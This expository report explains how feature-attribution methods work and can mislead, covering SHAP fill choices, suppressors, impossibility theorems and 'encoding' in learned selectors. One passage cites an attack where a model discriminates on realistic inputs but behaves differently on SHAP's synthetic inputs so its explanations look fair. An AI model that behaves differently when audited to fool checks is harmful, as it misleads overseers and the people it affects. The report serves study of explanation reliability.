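# Encoding in Feature-Attribution Explanations: How Highlighted Inputs Can Mislead, and a Formal Definition of the Problem

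## What a feature attribution tells its user

A feature attribution method explains a machine-learning model's prediction on a single input by marking the parts of that input that mattered, such as some pixels of a chest X-ray or a few words of a film review. Researchers use these marks to check models and to learn from them. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) cites one study that used attributions to show that COVID-19 detectors for chest X-rays can rely on signals unrelated to physiology, and another that used them to discover a new class of antibiotics.

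Work of this kind assumes that a marked feature carries information about the outcome. Puli and colleagues describe a simple case where it doesn't. Suppose a doctor wants to know which of a patient's measurements point to bacterial pneumonia rather than a common cold. The explanation method uses the whole record, including lab results, symptoms and vital signs. It marks the patient's height if the record makes pneumonia probable, and the patient's hair colour otherwise. Neither feature indicates pneumonia, but anyone who knows the rule can diagnose as accurately from the marks alone as from the full record, because height is marked exactly when pneumonia is likely. A test that measured only how well the explanation predicts the diagnosis would therefore rate this method very highly, while a doctor who assumed that marked features are informative would conclude that height matters for pneumonia.

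Puli and colleagues call this failure encoding. Roughly, it occurs when a reader can learn more about the answer from which features are marked than from what those features contain. The term is unrelated to one-hot encoding, which represents a category as a row of zeros with a single one, or to the encodings that turn text into bytes.

The model under study is usually a black box, a function f too complex for anyone to work out the reasons for a prediction from its parameters. It takes an input x made up of d features x_1, …, x_d, such as pixels, words or lab values, and predicts a label y. An attribution is a list of scores, one per feature, meant to measure how much each feature mattered to the prediction.

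### Three ways to compute the scores

The simplest score is a gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used gradients to draw saliency maps, which highlight the areas of an image that count towards a given class. The score of feature i is

s_i = |∂f(x)/∂x_i|

The gradient with respect to feature i measures how fast the output changes when feature i changes by a tiny amount. It is quick to compute but describes the function only very close to the current input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the only feature gets no credit, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

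Their own method, integrated gradients, avoids this by looking at the whole route to the input. The user first picks a baseline r, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, such as an all-black image. The score is then

IG_i = (x_i − r_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(r + t(x − r))/∂x_i dt

This is the distance feature i moves from the baseline, multiplied by its average gradient along the straight line from baseline to input. In the example above, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half, so the average is 0.5 and the feature's score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. Integrated gradients scores always sum to the difference between the predictions at the input and at the baseline, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

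The third method, SHAP, comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, with the features as the players:

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ F(S ∪ {i}) − F(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and F(S) is the model's expected output for someone who knows only the features in S. The factorials weight the terms so that φ_i is an average. If the features are revealed one at a time in random order, φ_i is the average change in the expected output when feature i is revealed.

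Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider a model that multiplies two features, at the input (1, 1). If an absent feature counts as 0, the product rises from 0 to 1 only when the second feature is added. Each feature is added second in half of the possible orders, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/2. Integrated gradients with the baseline (0, 0) give the same answer, but with the baseline (1, 0) they give the first feature 0 and the second feature 1, because only the second feature differs from the baseline. Both results are valid because they compare the same prediction with different starting points, but a user who sees only the scores can't tell which starting point was used. The methods can also disagree substantially on realistic problems. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between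 explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### From scores to an explanation

An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 scores, so in practice users look at the highest ones. Keeping the top k turns an attribution into a selection, the set of features that the explanation marks for one input. If three features score 0.05, 0.40 and 0.31 and k is 2, the selection contains the second and third. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) points out that a single attribution can therefore produce many explanations, depending on whether the user keeps the top one, five or ten percent. Some methods skip the scores and output a set directly. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) treats such a set as a coarse attribution whose only scores are zero and one.

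The selection is written v, or e(x) to show that it is a function of the input, and the values of the selected features are written x_v. Puli and colleagues define an explanation as the pair of selection and values. The selection is included because a number means little unless the user knows which feature it belongs to. For example, a heart rate above 110 can occur in a healthy patient, but a body temperature of 110°F is almost always fatal.

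The notation e(x) also shows the problem in the pneumonia example, because it makes explicit that the selection depends on the whole input x, including features that the method uses but leaves unmarked. A user who sees "height: 180 cm" learns both the value and that the method selected height. In that example, the user can infer the diagnosis from the selection even though the value is uninformative.

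### The switch example

To separate these two sources of information one needs some probability, and a toy problem from Puli and colleagues supplies convenient numbers. Three features a, b and c are independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1. If c = 1, the label y copies a. If c = 0, it copies b. In both cases the copy is correct 90% of the time and flipped otherwise. The feature c works as a switch, and features of this type, which decide which other features determine the label, go by the name of control-flow features. All eight inputs are equally likely:

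| a | b | c | Bit that y copies | Probability that y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | b | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | a | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | b | 0.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | a | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | b | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | a | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | b | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | a | 0.9 |

The distribution q(y | x_v) gives the probability of each label when only the values of the features in v are known. It is calculated by averaging the label probabilities over the rows that match those values. Four rows have a = 1, with probabilities 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 that y = 1, so q(y = 1 | a = 1) = 0.7. The same calculation gives 0.3 for a = 0, and the results for b are the same as for a. Given c alone, the probability is 0.5 whether c is 0 or 1. Given all three bits, it is either 0.9 or 0.1.

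So c on its own is independent of the label, meaning that learning c alone doesn't change the label's probabilities. But given a = 1, the probability that y = 1 is 0.9 if c = 1 and 0.5 if c = 0, so the label and c are conditionally dependent given a. The label is conditionally independent of a feature if learning that feature doesn't change the label's probabilities, given what is already known. For instance, given a = 1 and c = 1, the label is independent of b, because the probability that y = 1 is 0.9 for either value of b.

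Researchers usually measure how good a set of probabilities is by its log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the label that actually occurred. A perfect prediction scores 0 and everything else is negative. With natural logarithms, giving the true label a probability of 0.9 scores −0.11, a coin-flip guess of 0.5 scores −0.69, and 0.1 scores −2.30, so confident errors cost a lot. Averaging over all cases in the switch example, with the correct probabilities for each state of knowledge, gives the following:

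| Features known | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| none | −0.69 |
| c | −0.69 |
| a | −0.61 |
| a and c | −0.51 |
| a and b | −0.51 |
| a, b and c | −0.33 |

These averages are entropies with the sign reversed. Entropy measures how much uncertainty about the label remains for the best possible predictor. It is 0.69 with no knowledge of the input and 0.33 with full knowledge of it. The second figure is above zero because 10% of the labels flip at random. An explanation whose values carry no information about a balanced two-way label scores −0.69.

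### Predicting from part of an input

In the switch example, q(y | x_v) comes from a table. No such table is available for X-rays, and feeding the trained model an input with the other features blanked out does not work as a substitute. Covert and colleagues note that most models need every feature to make a prediction, so a blank has to be some number, often zero. The model cannot distinguish a zero that stands for "missing" from a zero that is a measurement.

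The switch example shows how badly this can fail. Suppose a model has learned the eight-row table perfectly, and the input is a = 1, b = 0, c = 1. To find out what a reveals by itself, a user sets b and c to zero. The model then receives (1, 0, 0) and returns 0.1 instead of the right answer, 0.7, because setting c to zero flips the switch rather than removing it.

Images pose a further problem, because a photograph with most of its pixels blacked out resembles nothing in the training data, and a model's output on unfamiliar inputs can be almost anything. Training a separate model for every subset of features would solve both problems, but this is impractical because even 20 features have more than a million subsets.

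The usual remedy is a single model trained to cope with missing features, which this report calls a masked-input predictor. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, built one as part of EVAL-X, their method for scoring explanations. In each training example, every feature has an independent 50% chance of being replaced by a mask token, a value the feature can never take, so that a missing feature can't be mistaken for a measurement. The model then predicts the label from the remaining features, and training adjusts it to raise the label's log-likelihood.

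In the switch example, the label is 1 in 70% of the training cases where only a is visible and a = 1, so the log-likelihood is highest if the model outputs 0.7 for those cases. The same reasoning applies to every other subset, so a perfectly trained masked-input predictor returns q(y | x_v) for any v. Because coin flips choose the mask independently of the input, the pattern of missing features has no connection with the label, and the predictor can learn only from the values it receives. If an explanation method chose the masks during training, the predictor could learn to infer the label from the pattern, as in the pneumonia example.

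Training is imperfect, and Puli and colleagues warn that poorly estimated probabilities can lead to mistakes in judging explanations. The risk seems particularly high for small selections from large inputs. If a fair coin decides whether each of 10,000 pixels stays visible, about half are visible in nearly every training example, so the predictor almost never trains on a single visible pixel and has to extrapolate to that case.

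### Explaining the data or explaining a model

A feature attribution can explain either the true label or a model's output. A researcher looking for signs of diabetes in heart recordings wants features that predict the disease in actual patients. An auditor checking a hospital's software wants the features that drive the software's output, right or wrong. Puli and colleagues call the first a data explanation and the second a model explanation, and observe that the literature often mixes the two.

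An explanation of the model and an explanation of the data can differ for the same input. In the switch example, a poor model might learn only to output 0.7 when a = 1 and 0.3 when a = 0. A good explanation of this model marks only a, but a good explanation of the data has to include the switch c, because c determines which bit the label copies.

Data explanations and model explanations differ formally only in where the labels come from. Both use inputs from the population. In a data explanation, y is the observed outcome or a human annotator's label for the input; in a model explanation, y is drawn from the model's output probabilities. A masked-input predictor trained on data labels estimates what a subset of features reveals about the world, while one trained on model labels estimates what the subset reveals about the model. The formulas are the same in both cases, with q denoting the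 relevant distribution.

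## Credit for features that matter only through correlation

To compute F(S), the expected output in the SHAP formula, a method has to fill in every feature outside the set S, and there are two common ways to do this. Conditional fill draws the missing features from their distribution given the known ones. If a patient's known height is 190 cm, the missing weight will be that of a tall adult. Independent fill draws the missing features from the whole population, ignoring the known ones, so the same patient may get the weight of a toddler. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional fill, but KernelSHAP, their algorithm for arbitrary models, approximates it with independent fill, which is much easier to compute.

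As Sarpong and Commey note, the two choices give the same result only when the features are independent. When features are correlated, one choice can give credit to a feature while the other gives it none.

### A proxy that the model never uses

Take two features that each follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1) and have correlation ρ. The model is simply f(x) = x_1. For normal features like these, someone who knows only x_2 should expect x_1 to equal ρx_2, which gives the following expected outputs:

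| Features known | Conditional fill | Independent fill |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x_1 | x_1 | x_1 |
| x_2 | ρx_2 | 0 |
| x_1 and x_2 | x_1 | x_1 |

SHAP averages over the orders in which the features could become known. In half of the orders, x_2 comes first, and with conditional fill it moves the expected output from 0 to ρx_2. In the other half, x_1 is already known and x_2 changes nothing. The score of x_2 is therefore ρx_2/2, and x_1 gets the remainder, x_1 − ρx_2/2. With a correlation of 0.8 and the input x_1 = 1, x_2 = 2, x_1 gets 0.2 and x_2 gets 0.8, four times as much, even though the model's output depends only on x_1.

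With independent fill, x_2 gets zero. Its gradient and its integrated gradients score are also zero, because changing x_2 never changes the output.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a starker version with two bits that are always equal. The model f = x_1 uses only the first bit. When both bits are 1, its output is 0.5 above its average, and conditional fill credits each bit with 0.25. A model that used only the second bit would get the same scores, so a user could not tell from the scores which bit the model uses.

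### A suppressor that carries no information about the label

In the proxy example, x_2 helps someone guess the output, but *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) describes a case where the credited feature is useless by itself. The label z is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature is the label plus noise, x_1 = z + η, and the second is the noise alone, x_2 = η. The model f(x) = x_1 − x_2 subtracts the noise and recovers the label perfectly, but a model with only x_2 could do no better than chance.

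Statisticians call a feature like x_2 a suppressor. It has no relation to the label on its own, but it improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, in which the prevalence of a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model predicts the disease by comparing each reading with what is normal for the patient's age.

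An input with label z = 1 and noise η = −2 has x_1 = −1 and x_2 = −2, so the output is −1 − (−2) = 1. The gradient has magnitude 1 for both features. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero multiplies each value by its slope, which gives −1 to x_1 and +2 to x_2. SHAP with independent fill gives the same scores. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) explains that, for a linear model, this method scores feature i as its weight times its distance from the mean, β_i(x_i − μ_i). The feature with all the information about the label therefore gets a negative score, while the suppressor's score is twice the output.

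Conditional fill makes the scores less extreme but does not remove the problem. Suppose the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 2. Knowing x_2 alone leaves the expected output at 0, while knowing x_1 = −1 alone gives an expected output of about −0.24. x_2 therefore adds 0 when it comes first, and 1.24 when it comes second and moves the expectation from −0.24 to 1. Its score is the average of the two, 0.62, which leaves 0.38 for x_1.

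| Score of x_2 | Proxy example | Suppressor example |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (absolute value) | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0 | 2 |
| SHAP, independent fill | 0 | 2 |
| SHAP, conditional fill | 0.8 | 0.62 |

A user who keeps only the top feature would see "x_2 = −2" under either form of SHAP, and that value alone gives no information about the label. But with integrated gradients or independent fill, x_2 gets the larger absolute score only when the noise has the opposite sign to the label, so someone who knows the method can infer from this explanation that the label is +1. The inference depends on x_2 having been selected, so this example contains some encoding as well as misplaced credit.

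The result also holds when the noise in the two features is correlated but not identical, a case Wilming and colleagues analyse. By their formulas, with a noise correlation of 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the best linear classifier has weights of 0.70 on the informative feature and −0.71 on the suppressor. Permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values and measures how much the error grows, is 1.91 for the informative feature and 0.51 for the suppressor.

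It is less clear how often this happens with real data. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports simulations in which SHAP and several other methods failed to reject suppressors, but it says that the practical effect of suppressors is hard to estimate and may vary considerably between domains.

### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers disagree about whether these scores are errors, and much of the disagreement comes down to what each side thinks an attribution should describe.

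Janzing and colleagues set out to explain the algorithm, whose inputs cause its output whatever the causal relations between the corresponding quantities in the real world. To find out what an input does, one should therefore intervene, setting it to a value and leaving the other inputs as they were. Observing that x_2 is high changes what one should believe about x_1, but setting x_2 to a high value in the computer does not change x_1. On this view, independent fill is the correct definition of SHAP, and SHAP's creators were right to use it in practice even though they presented it as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues wrote partly to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional distribution.

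This position implies that x_2 should get zero credit in the proxy example. It also implies that the credit for the suppressor is correct, since the output of x_1 − x_2 changes when x_2 changes.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that independent fill has a problem too, because it creates inputs that could never occur. If a dataset includes a third feature that is the product of the first two, replacing it independently almost always breaks that relationship. The model has learned nothing about such inputs, but its behaviour on them still affects the scores. They cite an attack that exploits this weakness. The attacker's model discriminates on realistic inputs but behaves differently on the artificial ones that KernelSHAP generates, so its explanations look fair.

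Conditional fill avoids impossible inputs but requires a model of how all d features relate to each other, in principle a separate distribution for each of the 2^d subsets. It is also sensitive to duplicates, so a user could change the apparent ranking of features just by including a redundant column. Suppose a model outputs 1 only if two independent fair bits A and B are both 1, and the input is (1, 1). The average output is 0.25, so there is 0.75 to distribute, and each bit gets 0.375. Now add a feature C that is always equal to B. Under the formulas of Kumar and colleagues, A's score rises to 0.417, while B and C get 0.167 each. The predictions are unchanged, but A, which had tied with B, now has two and a half times B's score.

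Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the goal. They recommend independent fill for explanations meant to be "true to the model" and conditional fill for those meant to be "true to the data", and they tested each case with an experiment.

The first used loan records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP score, and then replaced up to ten features with their average values in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the independent-fill ranking. This is a reasonable illustration but weak evidence, because for a linear model the independent-fill score is by definition the change that results from setting a feature to its mean, so the test strongly favored that ranking.

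The second experiment used measurements of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and give the others a weight of zero. Conditional fill recovered more of the 40 genes because it spread credit to correlated genes that the lasso had dropped. Independent fill gave similar results when applied to an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights across correlated features. The elastic net took seconds to fit, while estimating the conditional distributions took six hours. When the goal is discovery, it may therefore be more practical to change the model than the explanation method.

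Haufe and colleagues set a stricter requirement, which they call the statistical association property. A method has it if a feature only gets significant importance when it has a statistical association with the label:

importance of x_j ≠ 0 ⇒ x_j and y are not independent

The proxy in the first example passes this test if the label depends on x_1, because x_2 is then associated with the label too, but the suppressor fails. Haufe and colleagues list gradients, integrated gradients, LIME (which approximates a model locally with a simpler one) and both forms of SHAP among the methods that credit suppressors. A method can therefore be "true to the data" in Chen and colleagues' sense and still fail Haufe and colleagues' test.

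Their argument rests on how people use explanations. A radiologist who sees importance assigned to tissue unrelated to cancer may reject a model that works well. A scientist may spend time testing a feature that has nothing to do with the disease under study. A bank customer who changes a suppressor may get a better score from the model without becoming any more likely to repay the loan.

These are real risks, but the property seems too strict as a general definition of importance. In the switch example, the feature c is independent of the label on its own but improves the prediction once a is known. A rule that never credits c would hide part of how the label comes about. Haufe and colleagues describe the property as necessary for certain uses. It is more convincing for users who will look at features one at a time than for users who want to know how features combine.

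A simple method with the property scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the suppressor example, this gives 1 for x_1 and 0 for x_2, as desired. But in the switch example, with a model that has learned the correct probabilities, it also gives 0 for c, even though the model uses c.

### Auditing for indirect influence

In the proxy example, x_2 could be a protected characteristic such as ethnicity. A lender might remove ethnicity from its model but keep postcode, which carries much of the same information in a segregated city. Redlining, the practice of refusing loans to certain neighbourhoods, worked this way. An auditor who uses independent fill will find that ethnicity has a score of exactly zero. The score is correct in that the model doesn't read ethnicity, but it is misleading about who gets loans.

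Kumar and colleagues call this the indirect influence debate. On one side they place Adler and colleagues (2018), who hold that one can estimate a feature's information content by trying to predict it from the remaining features, and who study how much a model's accuracy depends on such indirect information. Conditional fill fits this view because it gives a score to any unused feature that helps predict the ones in use. On the other side, Merrick and Taly (2019) consider it paradoxical to credit a feature when changing it can't change the output.

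Chen and colleagues demonstrated the effect with health survey data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index (BMI). Independent fill gave BMI no importance, while conditional fill gave it some and lowered the relative scores of the other features. Chen and colleagues suggest that the same approach could reveal a model's reliance on a deliberately excluded sensitive feature, though they acknowledge that an ordinary correlation analysis could also find the proxies.

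A positive score is also hard to interpret. Under conditional fill, it may mean only that two groups differ in some legitimate input such as income. Under any of the methods in the table above, it may mean that the model uses the protected characteristic as a suppressor. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature salience* that a model of reoffending risk could include race or sex only to remove their influence on other features, which may be desirable. An auditor cannot tell that model from one that penalises a group by looking at the attribution score. Two auditors who disagree about whether to count a proxy as a separate feature will also report different scores for the same software. An audit for indirect influence therefore needs other evidence about how the characteristic, its proxies and the outcome are related.

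### Two impossibility theorems

Integrated gradients and SHAP have the completeness property described earlier and are also linear, which means that the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their scores. Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) proved that if the possible models form a rich enough class, as neural networks do, scores from methods with both properties can be no better than random guessing for inferring how the model behaves when a feature changes.

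An example with one feature shows why. Suppose the output is 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 2. Completeness requires the score to equal the change in output, which is 1, whatever happens in between. The output could be rising, flat or falling at x = 2, so the user can't tell from the score whether a slightly larger x would raise or lower the prediction. If the user knew the model was linear, they could calculate the slope from the score, so the theorem depends on the assumption of a rich class. The score still measures the difference in output from the baseline, and the theorem isn't specifically about correlation.

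Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, summarise this theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist. That is a mistake, as integrated gradients satisfies both. Their own theorem is about something else, namely what happens to a ranking of features when someone trains the model again. It uses three definitions:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places feature j above feature k whenever j has the higher importance in that model.
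- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
- It is complete if it orders every pair, with no ties. (This is unrelated to the completeness of integrated gradients.)

The theorem assumes that for any two features j and k in a correlated group, j is more important than k in some model and less important in another. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. A complete ranking must place one of the two features above the other, say j above k. A stable ranking must then place j above k for every model, including the one where k is more important, so it isn't faithful to that model. Caraker and colleagues verified the proof with Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments.

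Correlation alone does not guarantee the assumption, even though the paper's subtitle presents the impossibility as holding "under collinearity". In the proxy example, if the label depends only on x_1 and training data is plentiful, well-trained models should all rank x_1 first despite the correlation of 0.8. The assumption is most plausible for features that are nearly interchangeable. Caraker and colleagues give the example of income and debt-to-income ratio in a credit model, where retraining with a different random seed can change which of the two is ranked as the main reason for a decision. In their survey, 68% of 77 public datasets showed unstable rankings.

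The theorem does not rule out a faithful ranking of features for one particular model, which may be all that a customer who was refused a loan needs. Its conclusion is also easy to avoid by allowing ties. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP importances over at least 25 separately trained models, which they report reduces reversals to below 1%. Interchangeable features then tie. However, the average describes what models of this type tend to learn, so it no longer explains the one model in use.

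### Whether scores follow information or visual contrast

The arguments so far rest on the assumption that attributions reflect what a model has learned, even if users misread them. Clark and colleagues tested this assumption on images. They made three training sets from 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In the confounded set, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped predict the label. In the balanced set, it appeared on half of the images of each animal and carried no information. The third set had no watermarks.

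They then trained convolutional neural networks, a standard architecture for images, on each set. The networks trained on the confounded set clearly used the watermark. Their area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of classification performance where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, was 92.3 on similar test images but 79.0 on balanced ones. Networks trained on the balanced set scored about 89 on all three kinds of test image.

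If attributions show what a model relies on, the watermark should get much more importance in the first group of networks than in the second. Clark and colleagues applied five methods, including integrated gradients and a variant of SHAP, and divided the average importance of pixels in the watermarked area by the average for the whole image. The ratio was around 2 when the test image had a watermark and around 1 when it didn't, regardless of how the network had been trained. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, while the network's training set (confounded or balanced) explained 2% to 3%. An edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network, produced similar maps.

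Clark and colleagues also repeated the test with inverted colour values, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black. The images looked the same and the networks performed equally well, but for three of the five methods the watermark now tended to lower the area's importance instead of raising it. One would expect this from integrated gradients, because its formula multiplies the average gradient by the distance from the baseline. If the baseline is all zeros, a bright watermark is far from it under the normal colour values and close to it under the inverted ones.

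A second experiment changed the lightness of whole images of animals and vehicles. When networks were trained on images whose lightness correlated with the label, their scores fell from 96.8 to 64.3 once that correlation was removed, so they relied heavily on lightness. Yet four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in brighter images than in darker ones, regardless of how the network had been trained.

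The comparison between confounded and balanced networks is the strongest part of this evidence. The high scores from networks trained without watermarks are harder to judge, because an unfamiliar bright shape may affect their output, and their performance dropped from 89.8 to 87.1 on the balanced test images. The study used one type of network and the default settings of each method. It also did not control the animals themselves, which may have received as much importance as the watermark. The difference between confounded and balanced networks was statistically significant, so the methods were at least slightly sensitive to what the networks had learned, but it was too small for an auditor to see in a single heat map.

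### Using causal knowledge to move the credit

*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) traces the suppressor problem to collider bias. A collider is a variable with two causes. Causes that are unrelated in the population become related among cases with the same collider value, because if one cause is absent, the other has to account for that value.

Their main example is a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. Diabetes (Y = 1) affects 15% of patients and raises glucose by 40, while each unit of carbohydrate C raises it by 0.4:

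G = 85 + 0.4 C + 40 Y + noise

Breakfast has no effect on whether the patient has diabetes, so knowing C alone leaves the probability at 15%. But suppose the glucose reading is 130 and the noise has a standard deviation of 10, as Martin and Haufe assume. The probability of diabetes is then about 87% if C is 40 but about 21% if C is 60, because the larger breakfast explains the high reading. SHAP includes this comparison in its average and gives high carbohydrate intake a negative score. A careless reader could conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

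The proposed remedy changes one part of the Shapley formula. The usual version measures how much feature j changes the expected label when someone has observed the features in S. Martin and Haufe instead suppose that someone has set the features in S to certain values:

E[Y | x_j, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

The notation do(S) means that an outside intervention fixes the features in S, which cuts them off from their usual causes. If someone sets glucose to 130 artificially, it no longer carries any information about breakfast or diabetes. Breakfast then provides no information about diabetes, so its score is zero. Glucose, the feature that contains the signal, still gets credit for being more informative once breakfast is known and the noise can be removed.

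Martin and Haufe prove that a feature gets a score of zero if no open path connects it to the label in the causal graph. They also argue against scoring each feature alone, since some features matter only in combination. Their example, the product of two 0/1 coin flips, doesn't show this, because each coin alone changes the expected product. The switch example does show it. All three bits are causes of the label and independent of each other, so setting a bit has the same effect as observing it. For the input a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, the expected label is 0.4 above average, and c gets 0.2 of that 0.4. The method can therefore give the breakfast suppressor a score of zero and still give credit to a control-flow feature.

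The method requires the user to know the causal graph. Martin and Haufe either specified it, took it from earlier research on a set of proteins or, in simulated linear systems, recovered it with an algorithm that needs special assumptions about the noise. They also assume no hidden common causes. The method needs new models for every subset of features, so it doesn't scale in its current form. It also doesn't apply directly to images, where a given pixel has no fixed meaning. The scores describe the label rather than the output of a particular model, so this is a method for data explanations.

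*Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2026) addresses the opposite complaint, that correlated features can get too little credit. A common way to measure a feature's importance across a whole population is to remove it, retrain the model and see how much the error increases. If two features are identical, removing either one doesn't increase the error, so both score zero even if together they determine the outcome. Those scores are right for someone deciding which measurements to stop collecting, but they describe poorly where the predictive information is.

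Their method first transforms the features into new variables that are independent of each other. It then measures how much of the prediction's variance depends on each one. Finally, it passes this importance back to the original features, according to how strongly each feature varies with each new variable.

For linear models with normal features, the method reduces to a classical formula that applies to the proxy example. With a correlation of 0.8, the new variables have importances of 0.8 and 0.2. The squared sensitivities of x_1 to them are also 0.8 and 0.2, and those of x_2 are 0.2 and 0.8. So x_1 gets 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and x_2 gets 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Removing each feature and retraining would give 0.36 to x_1 and 0 to x_2, leaving most of the variance unattributed.

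Du and colleagues state that a high score doesn't mean a feature is necessary. Nor does it mean the feature is informative by itself. In a version of the suppressor example where the signal and the noise are both standard normal, the same formula gives x_2 a score of 0.25 out of 1, although x_2 is independent of the label. The scores also depend on which of many possible transformations is used to make correlated features independent. Du and colleagues use a form of optimal transport, which minimizes how much the data moves. Other ways of measuring that movement lead to different scores, so Du and colleagues advise users to report the settings along with the results.

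## Explainers that learn to pass on the answer, and attempts to stop them

SHAP has to run a model on many subsets of features for every prediction it explains, which is slow. In the late 2010s, researchers began to train neural networks that take an input and output a selection of features in a single pass. Two popular examples are L2X ("learning to explain", 2018) and INVASE (2019). Researchers have used such methods to mark image regions, important sentences and the measurements behind predictions of patient mortality. Researchers first noticed encoding in these methods, and it happens because of how the methods are trained.

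### Two networks with one objective

Both methods train two networks together. The selector receives the whole input x and outputs a selection v = e(x). The predictor receives the selected values, with a blank in place of every other feature, and predicts the label. INVASE adjusts both networks to maximise the average of

log p(y | x_v, v) − λ|v|

Here p is the probability that the predictor assigns to the true label, |v| is the number of selected features, and λ is the penalty per feature. L2X replaces the penalty with a fixed number of features, k. Jethani and colleagues treat the two objectives as versions of the same constrained problem.

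The selector is meant to learn to find the features that best predict the label. The second v in the formula causes a problem because the predictor's input shows which features are blank. Since the predictor trains on the selector's own choices, it can learn any regular link between the blanks and the label. A correct prediction earns the same reward whether the information came from the feature values or from the pattern of blanks.

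Karner (2026), in *Information Theory for Personalised Explainable AI*, traces the oversight to a proof in the original L2X paper. According to the theorem, optimizing the L2X objective is equivalent to choosing, for each input, the features whose values best predict the output. But one step of the proof uses the probability of the selected values in place of the joint probability of those values and the selection, so the contribution of v disappears. Karner gives a counterexample with two independent features, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, and a model that outputs their product. Neither feature alone carries any information about the product. But if the selector marks the first feature when the product is 1 and the second when it is −1, the predictor can always recover the output, so this selector is optimal for L2X with k = 1.

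### Degenerate rationales in text

Researchers who work on text had already described the effect. They call the words that a selector marks a rationale. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes a failure called degeneration, in which the rationale carries the label through trivial signals such as punctuation or position. For instance, a selector could mark only the first word of every text in one class and only the last word in the other. This rationale is short and predicts perfectly but explains nothing. The paper also gives an example from real beer reviews, in which a reviewer complained that a beer was cloudy and looked like swamp water. A selector that also received the predicted label as input marked a full stop, the word "looks" and the word "no" twice.

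A reader would probably notice a rationale made of punctuation, but *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes a case that is harder to spot. A selector first classifies a text as negative because of the word "Iran", then marks the word "disappointed" based on that class. The predictor gets the right answer, and the user sees a sensible reason that played no part in the decision.

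*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* addresses this with a third network, which predicts the label from the words that the selector left out. Training rewards the selector when this complement predictor does badly. If the selector marks only first and last words, nearly all of the useful words remain outside the rationale, so the complement predictor succeeds and training penalizes the selector. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) instead adds a rival selector, which learns to produce rationales that look the same from texts of the wrong class. Almost every text contains a full stop, so the rival can easily match a punctuation code, and the first selector does better by choosing words that are typical of its class.

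### One feature can signal the class

Jethani and colleagues proved two results about the joint objective. The first is that the best possible selector marks at most one feature per input if the input determines the label with certainty, there are no more classes than features, and the objective penalizes each additional feature.

In the proof, the selector receives the whole input, so it can determine the class itself. Suppose it assigns a different feature to each class and marks only the one for the input's class. The predictor can learn this assignment and predict the class with certainty, which gives a log-likelihood of 0, the highest possible value. Marking more features can't improve on that and increases the penalty. Images of handwritten digits have 10 classes and 784 pixels, so ten fixed pixel positions are enough, whatever their values.

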